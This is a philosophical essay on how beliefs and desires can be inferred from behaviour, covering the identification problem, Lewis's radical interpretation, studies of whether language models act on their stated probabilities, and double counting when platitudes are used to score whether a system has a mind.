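Offering the commuter a bet does not reveal how likely she thinks rain is. A bet that pays 4 units if it rains and costs 1 if it stays dry is fair to someone who puts rain at 0.2 and values a unit equally in either weather. It is also fair to someone who puts rain at 0.5 if a unit is worth 0.4 to her in rain and 1.6 in dry weather, because her expected gain and loss are then both 0.8.

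New evidence doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Her probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on the first account, and from 0.5 to 0.8 on the second. The expected losses from going without the umbrella and from carrying it become 5 and 1 on the first account, and 3.2 and 0.64 on the second. The ratio is five to one on both, so she still takes the umbrella. Whatever the evidence, both expected losses on one account are the same multiple of their counterparts on the other (here about 1.56), so the two accounts always predict the same choice.

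The ambiguity disappears if the observer assumes that carrying the umbrella is equally inconvenient for her in all weathers. The multiplier then has to be the same for rain and dry weather, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, it has to be 1. But this is an assumption about what she wants, and the observer has to make it before measuring what she believes. Asking her for the probability of rain also requires an assumption about her desires, that she wants to answer honestly.

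People who infer preferences from choices call this the identification problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists deal with it. By their count, a standard model with two states and two actions has 11 unknown numbers for the person's rewards, expectations and patience, but a complete record of behaviour supplies only 2 numbers.

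Researchers usually assume either the beliefs or the desires and infer the other. In an example from the survey, Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They assumed that a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form the beliefs could take. The assumption about reward is reasonable, but if a player were also saving energy for the next set, the beliefs inferred for her would be wrong. Economists more often assume that people's expectations match the real probabilities, and use that assumption to infer preferences.

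A good fit does not show that the assumption was right. Rawat and Rust point out that a model with the wrong rewards can match every observed choice and still mispredict what people do when circumstances change. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that if a model leaves out relevant states, the rewards it infers can include the effects of the traveller's beliefs. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because she believes it is closed may appear to dislike bridges.

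### Preferences that fit two sets of beliefs

A problem like the umbrella problem arises even if the burden of carrying does not vary with the weather. It appears in the decision theory that Lewis used to illustrate how mental states get their contents. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed this theory, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its main theorem. The theory assigns one utility U to each complete way the world could be. The desirability V of a proposition is the average utility of the worlds where it is true, weighted by their probability. People have preferences among propositions, such as preferring sun or cloud to rain.

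Suppose tomorrow will bring sun, cloud or rain, and nothing else matters. Here are two people:

| | Ann's probability | Ann's utility | Beth's probability | Beth's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Cloud | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rain | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

Ann thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and she would dislike rain as much as she would enjoy sun. Beth thinks sun is three times as likely as rain, but she would dislike rain three times as much as she would enjoy sun. Yet they rank every proposition in the same order. For example, "sun or cloud" has a desirability of 1/2 for Ann and 2/5 for Beth, and both rank it below sun and above cloud.

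To turn Ann into Beth, scale the utilities so that their overall average is zero, choose a number c, and set

P′(w) = P(w)[1 + cU(w)] and U′(w) = U(w)/[1 + cU(w)]

for each world w. In the example c is 1/2. The desirability of any proposition A then changes from V(A) to V(A)/[1 + cV(A)], which rises whenever V(A) rises, so the order stays the same. The only restriction is that 1 + cU(w) must be positive in every world. If utilities had no upper or lower limit, only c = 0 would meet this condition, and preferences would settle the probabilities.

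Probably no one's desires are unlimited in both directions. Elliott concludes more generally that even an ideally rational person's preferences do not always determine her beliefs and desires. Theorems that seem to show otherwise rely on conditions that real preferences need not meet.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

So far the observer has assumed that people choose the option they consider best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner D, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner includes all her rationality and bias. It also has to account for her false beliefs, since they affect how well she pursues her goals.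 A planner and a reward function fit the person if D(R) = π, where π is her actual policy.

They prove that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Even a perfect record of behaviour therefore cannot, by itself, rule out any hypothesis about what a person wants. The commuter, for example, may want to get soaked but be very bad at choosing actions that would achieve it.

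This may seem a trick that a preference for simple explanations would rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would not, and they give three simple explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- She wants only to perform whatever action the policy prescribes at that moment.
- She hates performing exactly those actions, and always does what she hates most.

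They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Adding a few lines to a program for any planner and reward that fit the policy turns it into a program for the policy itself. A few more lines turn that into a program for any of the three explanations above, so none of the three needs a program much longer than that of the simplest explanation that fits. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, and it describes a person who wants the opposite of what we thought and reliably acts against her own wishes.

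Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is considerably more complex than these. They argue that it must include precise facts about many biases, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from biases. These reasons are weak, because a sensible explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. If brains work by combining something like beliefs with something like desires, the sensible explanation may well be the shortest. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity does not rule out the explanation with everything reversed, which is nearly as short as the sensible one.

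Analytic functionalists can rule it out, because they can appeal to the platitudes as well as to simplicity. According to L3, a creature tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. A state that regularly made someone prevent q would not count as a desire for q, however short the program. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which observation cannot supply, about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. They add that people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's irrationality. Folk psychology is a plausible source of these assumptions. Still, L3 does not settle the umbrella case, because the commuter acts on her beliefs and desires whether she thinks the probability of rain is 0.2 or 0.5.

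In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn from data how a person plans. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She misjudged how long the work would take, and nobody would conclude that she wanted to lose sleep and be late. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. That assumption was not enough, because a person who consistently seeks a reward behaves exactly like one who consistently avoids its opposite. So they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

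One experiment tested whether biases could be learned from scratch, using simulated agents that moved around a grid with good and bad squares. One type of agent was overconfident and took a short path beside a penalty area because it underestimated the risk of slipping. An observer who thought its beliefs were accurate would have to conclude that it hardly minded the penalty. Learning how the agents planned worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network used for this was an imperfect planner, and its errors outweighed the method's gains. The experiment therefore gives little practical support for learning biases from scratch, though a better planner might change that.

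### Lewis on radical interpretation

Lewis had faced the same problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), where the task is to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires from the physical facts about him. As Elliott explains, Lewis used two principles. *Rationalisation* requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. *Charity* requires that he believe and desire what he ought to, given the life he has led, which means that he should reason from his evidence in roughly the way we do and have basic values that resemble ours. The correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies both principles, and if several do equally well, it is indeterminate which is correct.

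We can't use rationalisation to decide between the two accounts of the commuter, since her choice is reasonable on both, but we can use charity. If rain has followed one in five mornings like this one, and she has lived here for years, she probably gives rain a probability of 0.2. We can then use what she does to work out how bad each outcome is for her. If she lives where it rains every other day, 0.5 is the better guess.

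In later work, Lewis recast these ideas as principles of *fit*, which match contents to the causal roles of inner states, and principles of *humanity*, which favour beliefs and desires that make sense for a person to have. A basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, would be unintelligible. Elliott argues that critics misread Lewis when they treat evidence and behaviour as two separate constraints. One critic, Hattiangadi, compares them to voters, one ranking interpretations by their fit with Karl's evidence and the other by their fit with his behaviour. But neither ranking takes into account how Karl would have behaved if his evidence had been different. Karl may fear clowns because the sight of a red nose would make him run, even if he never sees a clown.

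Elliott's reading supports measuring belief and desire as a pair, and is consistent with Lewis's 1994 remark that the "contentful unit is the entire system of beliefs and desires". But as the forecast example showed, looking at how people would respond to other evidence does not solve the umbrella problem. Lewis expected the principles of fit to leave contents badly underdetermined, which is why he needed the principles of humanity.

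Those principles are only presumptions, and they can mislead an observer about someone unusual. A gloomy commuter might really give rain a probability of 0.5 in a dry climate and hate carrying an umbrella in the sun. Lewis's later theory handles such cases by assigning a state its content according to what that state typically does in members of a kind. If the commuter is in the state that most people are in when they believe rain is as likely as not, then she believes it too, even if another belief would make better sense of her own behaviour. But to apply the theory, an observer has to identify her internal state and have already interpreted other people.

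### Degrees of belief in language models

Lewis's presumptions about human wants may not apply to language models. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a test of a model's stated beliefs that assumes no particular desires. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked for a diagnosis, which the models could decline to give.

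If the stated probability is the model's real belief, then once we know it, the model's decision should give us no further information about whether the patient is ill. As the probability rises, the model's choices should also shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues had to make one assumption about desire, that the value of an action depends on whether the patient is ill and not on other details of the case. Without this assumption, any behaviour could be explained without beliefs, because the model might just like diagnosing certain patients.

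In all 16 tested combinations of four models and four medical tasks, the models' decisions contained some information that their stated probabilities left out. Using the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15 per cent on average for Llama-4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for the others. The second condition clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one.

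Even a perfect result would not show how strong the model's belief is, because both conditions depend only on how the stated probabilities order and distinguish the patients. A model that always stated 0.5 when it believed 0.2, and adjusted its other stated probabilities without reordering or merging any, would also pass. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving that the model holds it.

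Smolin and Wilder measured belief by asking for probabilities and fixed desire by stating the stakes. Their study covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Three of the 16 prompts for each case asked how likely something was, one as a number, one on a verbal scale and one as a choice of ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these left the stakes open, and 12 gave four levels of stakes in three forms: a threshold, a bet or the costs of errors. For instance, an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20 per cent should lead to the same decision as a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not.

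They inferred z, the model's degree of belief, from its answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. For the best models, the single stated number had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

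The umbrella problem is visible in their main formula, in which the probability of a "yes" to decision j depends on z as follows:

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z).

Raising the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the odds by four. If we multiply the odds for every z by four, logit(z) increases by log 4, and lowering αⱼ by βⱼ log 4 leaves every predicted decision unchanged. The model now seems more confident that the event will happen but more reluctant to act on it. We cannot tell from the decisions alone whether this description or the original is right. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the number a model states is, on average, its degree of belief.

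Given that assumption, Smolin and Wilder could check whether a model acted at the threshold in its instructions, which the formula does not guarantee. Of three models they compared, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to doing so. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This could be a fault in how the models use their beliefs, but Smolin and Wilder note that it could also be aversion to risk, which is a matter of desire.

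The best models act in line with what they state, which is good evidence for the simple account that they hold roughly the beliefs they state and adopt the stakes they are given. This evidence covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a model could write down a probability and compare it with the stated threshold. That is a real use of a belief, but it gives little evidence of what guides the model when nobody sets the stakes. Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs to the models predicts their behaviour, and accept that a sceptic could agree and still deny that the models believe anything.

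### Marks for belief and desire

Suppose an observer wants to give the commuter one mark for how accurate her beliefs are and another for how strongly she wants to stay dry. Assume that carrying an umbrella costs her the same in all weathers. She starts taking it when the forecast chance of rain reaches 10 per cent. At that point the two options must be about equally good for her, so

her probability of rain × cost of getting wet = cost of carrying.

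If she believes the forecast, getting wet is ten times as bad for her as carrying an umbrella. If she thinks rain is twice as likely as forecasters say, getting wet is only five times as bad. An observer who wrongly assumes that she trusts forecasts will rate her beliefs as more accurate than they are and her dislike of getting wet as twice as strong as it is. Her behaviour fits both ratings, and averaging them does not cancel the error, because both come from the same mistaken assumption.

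The observer should therefore choose a belief and a desire together, state the assumption that connects them, and recalculate both marks if that assumption changes. If several pairs remain plausible, the observer should report the range rather than pick one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to an agent's model of the world, and works out which actions are possible under the models that fit its behaviour.

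A mark for having beliefs and desires is safer than a mark for their contents, since the commuter has both a belief and a desire on either account of the umbrella. But it still depends on a shared assumption when the observer cannot see inside the system. If the typed-input planner sends a trolley the long way round a yard, it may have stored the information that the short way is blocked, or it may have a goal of keeping the short way clear. Inspecting its memory will show which explanation is right only if the observer can tell which entries are facts and which are goals. To tell them apart, the observer has to see how the entries work together, as with any joint assignment.

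## Platitudes that repeat one another

In the cabinet with the log and the task file, the file came out ahead by a single platitude, L4, which may largely repeat L3. Repetition can distort a score far more than that. Here are two further platitudes that nobody would dispute:

| | In everyday words | With the mental terms replaced |
|---|---|---|
| L7 | A creature that desires water and believes that reaching for the cup will get it tends to reach. | If it is in z towards having water, and in y towards "reaching for the cup will bring about having water", it tends to reach for the cup. |
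| L8 | A creature tends to do what it believes will satisfy its desires. | If it is in z towards q, and in y towards "doing A will bring about q", it tends to do A. |

Suppose the typed-input planner controls a mechanical arm, and people sometimes give it the goal of getting water. The planner earns marks for both new platitudes, so its score rises from 4 out of 6 to 6 out of 8. The recorder has no desires and earns neither, so its score falls from 3 out of 6 to 3 out of 8. Neither machine has changed, and anyone who accepted L3 was already committed to L7 and L8.

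We can make the gap as wide as we like by lengthening the list. If we add 94 platitudes like L7, about tea, blankets and bus fares, to the original six, the planner can score 98 out of 100 and the recorder 3. If we instead add 94 special cases of L1, about vans, gates and dogs, the recorder can score 97 and the planner 4.

If the original six platitudes imply L7 and L8, adding these two doesn't change which states realize the Ramsey sentence, because any states that make the six true make all eight true. But it does matter for near-realizations, where we have to count how many platitudes are satisfied. It also affects Lewis's cluster, since the recorder with the gate motor satisfies most of the six platitudes but only half of the eight.

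### Four kinds of overlap

Platitudes can overlap in four ways:

1. Restatement: each of two platitudes follows from the other, as with L3 and L8.
2. Instance: one platitude applies another to a particular case, as L7 applies L3 to water and a cup.
3. Consequence: one platitude follows from others without being an instance of any of them. For example, L1 and L2 together imply, more or less, that a creature tends to believe what is before its open eyes in good light.
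4. Partial overlap: neither platitude follows from the other, but they share some content. "Hungry or thirsty creatures tend to do what they believe will bring relief" and "Thirsty or cold creatures tend to do what they believe will bring relief" share the case of thirst.

All four are relations between the contents of platitudes, unlike correlation, which concerns the features that systems happen to have together.

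L8 restates L3 only if satisfying a desire for q just means bringing q about, which is the reading used in the right-hand column of the table. On another reading, L8 requires beliefs about one's own desires. A dog that wants its dinner and believes that barking will bring it fits L3 even if it has no idea that it has desires, but it may not fit L8 on this second reading. The second reading also puts a mental word inside the content of a belief, which caused the trouble in Bealer's argument about pain.

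The word "tends" makes it difficult to treat a consequence of other platitudes as a mere repetition of them. Suppose a creature perceives nine in ten of the things before its eyes and believes nine in ten of the things it perceives. If the two kinds of failure are independent, it believes about eight in ten of the things before its eyes, which is still a tendency. After seven such steps, the figure is below half. A claim at the end of a long chain of platitudes may therefore add something new. L7 does not have this problem, because L3 covers every goal and action, including water and reaching.

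Partial overlap is the hardest kind to define. The two platitudes must share a *part*, and explaining what counts as a part takes some work. A common consequence isn't enough, because any two claims have one. L1 and L3, for instance, both imply "L1 or L3".

L3 and L4 overlap less than they first seemed to. L3 describes what gets a creature to act, but not what makes it stop. To derive L4 from L3, we must also assume that the creature does *only* what it believes will bring about something it desires, and that it doesn't believe it can bring about what it already has. Without these assumptions, someone could satisfy L3 and keep pursuing things out of habit after getting them. So the file in the cabinet deserves some credit for L4. If the list had included the two assumptions as platitudes, L4 would have added nothing.

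### Eight features of desire

Published lists contain similar repetitions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Tim Schroeder gives eight features that might appear in a holistic theory of desire, on which a creature has a desire if it has enough of the features on some list. In shortened form, they are:

| | Feature | Mentions | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A creature typically desires p if and only if it is disposed to do what it believes likely to bring about p | belief | L3, L7, L8 |
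| 2 | ... if and only if it is disposed to be pleased when p seems true and displeased when p seems false | pleasure | 7 |
| 3 | ... if and only if it is disposed to believe that p is good | belief | 5 |
| 4 | ... if and only if it is disposed to attend to reasons to have p | neither | 8 |
| 5 | Creatures tend to desire what is good | neither | 3, 6, 7 |
| 6 | Creatures tend to desire what they need to survive and reproduce | neither | 5 |
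| 7 | Creatures normally desire pleasure and are averse to pain | pleasure | 2, 5 |
| 8 | Information about whether p tends to capture the attention of a creature that desires p | neither | 4 |

The first four items come from rival theories, each of which treats one feature as the essence of desire. Schroeder's own theory is that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. This theory contributes no item, presumably because nobody learns what desire is by hearing about reward-based learning. Schroeder adds that the list could be quite a bit longer, because there are so many platitudes about desire.

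Item 1 consists of L3 and its converse. Items 4 and 8 partly overlap. Someone who wants Ohio State to win a football game will notice reasons to want the win, but she will also notice people discussing the game, and only item 8 covers that. Item 7 nearly follows from item 2. If p is "I am feeling pleasure", item 2 implies that a creature typically desires pleasure if it is disposed to be pleased when it seems to be feeling pleasure, and it is hard to imagine a creature without that disposition. Item 5 follows from item 3 for any creature that can recognise what is good. If survival and pleasure are good, items 6 and 7 are largely instances of item 5.

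These overlaps matter because the holistic theory's verdict depends on whether a creature has *enough* of the features. A system might act on its goals and attend to whatever bears on them, but feel nothing, have no views about what is good, and have goals of no particular value. It would have three of the eight features (1, 4 and 8). If we count by topic instead (action, pleasure, goodness and attention), it would have two of the four. So if half is enough, the system qualifies when we count topics but not when we count features.

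Cappelen and Dever apply Schroeder's list to language models. They don't add up a score, and say that they are not trying to explain what makes a state a desire. They use the list to find features that a sceptic might say language models lack, and choose pleasure as one of the most promising. The sceptic argues that a desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure and displeasure, that language models cannot feel either, and that they therefore have no desires. Cappelen and Dever offer three replies:

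- People have desires without pleasure. Dever wants to run yet another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in its seeming that he has done so.
- We could think of pleasure and displeasure simply as motivational states, which desires produce and which in turn lead to action.
- If desire really does require felt pleasure, the evidence that language models have desires is also evidence that they feel pleasure.

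These are reasonable replies to the sceptic, but the second and third would lead to double counting in a score. Suppose each goal stored in the planner raises a priority number, and a high enough number triggers a command. On the second reply, the number could count as displeasure at not yet having reached the goal, so the same mechanism would earn the planner marks for both item 1 and item 2. On the third reply, a model gets its mark for pleasure because we have already credited it with desire. On the first reply, item 2 is left unsatisfied but this doesn't matter much, so neither problem arises.

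Pleasure and action may belong to different states. Carruthers distinguishes affective desires from goals in *Pleasure and Desire*, and thinks many philosophers have confused the two. If he is right, item 1 may describe goals while item 2 describes affective desires. The two items would then overlap less, but there might be no single state that fits both, as with the log and the file.

Schroeder's list covers only desire, and a matching list for belief would introduce another kind of repetition. Stalnaker defines belief by how it helps people get what they want. In a passage that Cappelen and Dever quote, he defines desiring a thing as tending to do whatever would bring it about, provided that one's beliefs are true. Both definitions describe the same connection between belief, desire and action as L3. Someone who added a belief score from one list to a desire score from the other would count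 that connection twice.

### What belongs on the list, and with what weight

Even the strict view of platitudes in *Platitudes and Metaphysics* does not exclude repetitions. A person who accepted L3 and denied L7 would seem not to have understood one of them, so on that view L7 is a platitude if L3 is. On the generous view, L3, L7 and L8 all qualify easily.

Weights do not solve the problem either. According to *Platitudes and Metaphysics*, we could base them on how widely people share a belief, how certain they are of it, or how far they take it for granted. All of these come in degrees. But an instance can never be less probable than the generalisation that implies it, so anyone who is consistent will be at least as sure of L7 as of L3:

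Pr(L7) ≥ Pr(L3).

A psychologist might well doubt the general claim that people act on their desires while being certain of the platitudes about thirsty people and cups. Weighting by certainty would then give each of the 94 platitudes about tea and blankets more weight than L3.

*Platitudes and Metaphysics* calls the choice of weights "a vexed question". People tend to give more weight to the respects in which their own theory does well than to those in which it does badly. They also overestimate how important any single platitude is. Physicists once *defined* momentum as mass times velocity, and then relativity showed that the two are not quite proportional. They concluded that they had been wrong about momentum, not that it didn't exist, because enough of their other beliefs about it were still true. This is a reason to be cautious about making L3 compulsory, as the critic of the recorder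 wanted.

### Purging the list

The obvious remedy is to strike out any platitude that follows from the others. This removes L7, and either L3 or L8. *Platitudes and Metaphysics* mentions a similar idea in a note, that the platitudes might be "some privileged organization" of the sentences we accept, such as a set that implies everything we believe on the subject. But many sets can do that.

Sometimes the result depends on which platitude we strike out first. The direct version of L3 is the platitude that a creature tends to do what it desires to do. L3 implies the direct version, because doing a thing trivially brings it about that one has done it. But L6 and the direct version together imply L3, if we ignore the slight weakening that comes from combining tendencies. A creature that desires q and believes that doing A is a means to q tends to desire to do A, and so tends to do A.

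If all three are on the list, we can therefore strike out either L3 or the direct version and lose nothing. But an animal that scratches when it wants to scratch, and never does one thing as a means to another, fits the direct version but not L3 or L6. It scores 1 out of 2 if we strike out L3, and 0 out of 2 if we strike out the direct version.

Purging also leaves the scores dependent on how finely we divide the platitudes. None of L1 to L6 follows from the others, so purging removes nothing. If we join L3, L4 and L6 with "and" into one long platitude about goals, the resulting list of four has the same consequences as the list of six, and again none of its items follows from the others. The planner scored higher on the list of six, but on the new list the recorder scores 3 out of 4 (L1, L2 and L5) and the planner scores 2 out of 4 (L5 and the long platitude).

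Lewis asked only that ordinary people recognise the principles of folk psychology once someone had explained them, so the long platitude could still qualify even if it is artificial and ordinary people would state its three parts separately. Elliott reports that Lewis expected a systematic statement of these principles to look much like Bayesian models of learning and decision, in which agents revise probabilities in light of evidence and choose the action with the best expected result, though he did not think real people live up to such models.

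A simple version of such a theory might have three principles: creatures learn from their senses, their beliefs are reasonably coherent, and they choose actions they believe will serve their desires. The first covers L1 and L2, the second covers L5, and the third covers L3, L4, L6, L7 and L8. The recorder satisfies the first two principles and the planner satisfies the last two, so each now satisfies two of the three.

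### Miller's weather reports

A score can depend on vocabulary as well as on how we divide the platitudes. David Miller showed this in the 1970s, in a debate about what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives his example. Suppose it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, and three forecasters all get something wrong. It seems natural to rank them by counting their errors. Now define two new words. The weather is *Minnesotan* if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and *Arizonan* if it is hot if and only if it is windy. Translating the forecasts into the new words gives the following:

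| | Old words | Errors | New words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| First forecast | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Second forecast | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Third forecast | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The forecast that ranks best in the old vocabulary ranks worst in the new one. Neither vocabulary contains any redundancy, because the three conditions in each can hold or fail independently of one another.

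The same trick works on minds. Suppose a complete mind perceives, draws inferences and acts on goals, while a planner lacks only perception and a stone lacks all three. Now describe systems by whether they perceive, whether they perceive if and only if they infer, and whether they perceive if and only if they act on goals. The planner fails all three conditions because it infers and acts on goals without perceiving. The stone fails only the first, since it neither perceives, infers nor acts on goals. By this count the stone is closer to having a mind than the planner is.

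Logically, the two vocabularies are exactly alike. We have to define the new words with "if and only if", which may make them seem artificial, but someone who grew up with them could call ours artificial for the same reason. For that person, "rainy" would mean "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

One of the two replies that the encyclopedia treats as live is that some words, presumably including "hot" and "rainy", stand for real features of the world, while the others stand for arbitrary combinations. One might recognise the real features by their part in causal relations. This suits functionalists, since they define mental states by causes and effects. A state of perceiving can cause a belief, but it is hard to see what a stone's failure both to perceive and to infer could cause. Britton, in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, agrees that an answer to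 Miller needs a substantive metaphysical account of when properties are identical, and argues that an earlier attempt to avoid metaphysics by appealing to what we can know does not work. If Britton is right, platitudes alone cannot determine the score, because being common knowledge does not make a word stand for a real feature.

The other reply is that the two descriptions differ in meaning. Pavel Tichý argued that a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities are next to it. "Cold, rainy and windy" differs from the truth in one respect, while its supposed translation differs in three, so they cannot both describe the same possibility. The reversal then disappears, because the second table column does not translate the first. But according to the encyclopedia, people who use different vocabularies could not then compare their theories unless some vocabularies really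 are better than others. This reply therefore seems to depend on the first.

### Counting only what is relevant

The debate about closeness to truth also produced several ways to correct for double counting. Karl Popper had proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false consequences without fewer true ones. Miller and Tichý independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is ever closer to the truth than any other. Part of the reason is that adding a truth to a false theory also adds a false consequence. If a theory implies a falsehood f, and we add a truth t that it did not already imply, the theory now also implies "t and f". Popper's definition counts this as a new false consequence, although its only mistake is f, which was already counted.

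Gemes points out a related problem with counting a claim as partly true whenever it has a true consequence. If it is hot and rainy, then "it is cold and dry" is wholly false. But it implies "it is cold or it is rainy", which is true, so it would count as partly true, as would almost any other claim. Similarly, L3 implies "L3 or this thing is heavy", which is true of a heavy stone, but the stone should not get part of a mark for L3.

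Schurz and Weingartner (2010), in *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem ...*, treat a theory as a conjunction of parts and count only its *relevant* elements. The idea of relevance comes from Schurz (1991), in *Relevant deduction*, where a valid deduction is irrelevant if some component of its conclusion could be replaced by anything without making the deduction invalid. The step from "it is hot" to "it is hot or rainy" is irrelevant because "rainy" could be replaced in this way. With this restriction, Schurz and Weingartner can say that if it is hot and rainy, "hot and dry" is closer to the truth than "dry", which is closer than "cold and dry".

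Their method works less well for L3 and L7, because it gives different results for two logically equivalent versions of L7. If L7 is a statement about one goal and one action, the step from L3 to L7 is relevant, because we cannot replace "desires water" or "tends to reach" with just any expression and keep the step valid. But we can also write L7 as L3 with two extra conditions: for any q and any A, if the creature desires q, believes that doing A will bring about q, *q is having water, and A is reaching for the cup*, then it tends to do A. The step is now irrelevant, because the result would still follow from L3 if we replaced the words in italics with any other condition.

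Gemes (2006), in *Content & Watkins's account of natural axiomatizations*, gives a rule that deals with L7 more directly. Gemes asks what makes a set of axioms a natural way of stating a theory, and requires every axiom to be part of the theory's content. Gemes excludes a consequence from that content if the theory also implies something stronger whose non-logical words all occur in the consequence. If a theory implies that all ravens are black, then "all ravens that live in Ohio are black" is not part of its content, because the first claim is stronger and its words all occur in the second.

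We can apply this rule to the list in three steps:

1. Write L7 as L3 with the two extra conditions. L3 is stronger, and all its non-logical words occur in L7, so L7 goes.
2. Translate L8 into the words of L3, using the fact that bringing about q satisfies a desire for q. Neither is stronger than the other, so the rule keeps both. Gemes mentions a possible further requirement, that an axiom have no shorter logical equivalent. More simply, we can treat equivalent platitudes as one.
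3. Count again. The list is back to six, the recorder has 3 out of 6, and the planner has 4 out of 6.

This is the result we wanted, but it depends on the choice of words. Suppose someone replaces L7 with "A thirsty creature that believes reaching for the cup will get it water tends to reach", and defines "thirsty" as desiring water. The new platitude doesn't contain the word "desire", which L3 does. The rule therefore gives no reason to exclude it, and the planner gets its extra mark back. We could require that every defined word first be replaced by its definition, but Miller's example shows that logic does not determine which words are the defined ones.

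Stephen Yablo and Kit Fine define parts of content without relying so directly on sentences. For Yablo, claim A is part of claim B if A follows from B and A's subject matter is included in B's. Fine requires that every state that makes B true contain a state that makes A true, and that every state that makes A true be contained in a state that makes B true. "It is hot" is therefore part of "it is hot and rainy". But "it is hot or rainy" is not part of "it is hot", because rain alone can make the first claim true and is no part of what makes the second true.

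On Fine's account, it is natural to say that L7 is part of L3, since the facts that make L3 true include the creature's tendency to reach for the cup when it wants water. L7 then adds nothing to the score of a system that already has credit for L3. The account also makes sense of partial overlap. The platitudes about hungry, thirsty and cold creatures share the part about thirst, so we should count that part only once.

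| Repair | L7 | L8 | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schurz and Weingartner's relevant elements | Depends on how we write it | Equivalent to L3 | A set of basic sentences |
| Gemes's rule for axioms | Not part of the content | Stays, unless equivalent platitudes count as one | A set of basic non-logical words |
| Fine's parts | Part of L3 | Has the same parts as L3 | A set of basic states |

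All three repairs have to start from something basic. Schurz and Weingartner themselves discuss dependence on language as a problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the main difficulties for their approach. Fine starts from states instead of words, so a new word for thirst doesn't affect his account. But he still has to say which states are basic, and on Miller's example, like Tichý, he denies that the two vocabularies express the same claims.

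The repairs work best when the new platitude is clearly a special case or a paraphrase of an existing one. L7 and L8 should not have raised the planner's score, and we can see this without a theory of real features, because both follow from L3 in words that everybody already uses. Comparing the planner with the recorder is harder. We can use Fine's notion of parts to separate L3, L4 and L6 again, since each is a part of the long platitude that joined them. But L7 is part of L3 in the same sense, and so is a similar claim about every other goal and action.

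If we count all these small parts, platitudes that cover more cases get more weight. L3 pairs goals with actions, so with 100 possible goals and 50 possible actions it would have 5,000 parts. If there were 200 kinds of visible thing, L1 would have only 200. The planner would score far higher just because of that pairing. If we stop dividing at L3 and L1, each counts once, but nothing in the notion of a part requires us to stop there. We would have to decide that acting on one's desires and seeing what is in front of one matter equally to having a mind, and no test for redundancy can establish that.

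## Correlated indicators and evidence counted twice

An observer can count one fact twice even when no two indicators on the list overlap in content. Suppose the typed-input planner steers a trolley towards the gate and, when asked, names the gate as its goal. A system could do either without the other, so a test for overlap would keep both indicators on the list, even if a single stored sentence produces both behaviours.

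Whether counting both is a mistake depends on what the score is for. A *realization score* measures how closely a system fits the definition of a mind. An *evidential score* measures how strongly the observations support the claim that a system has some mental property, which the observer usually can't check directly.

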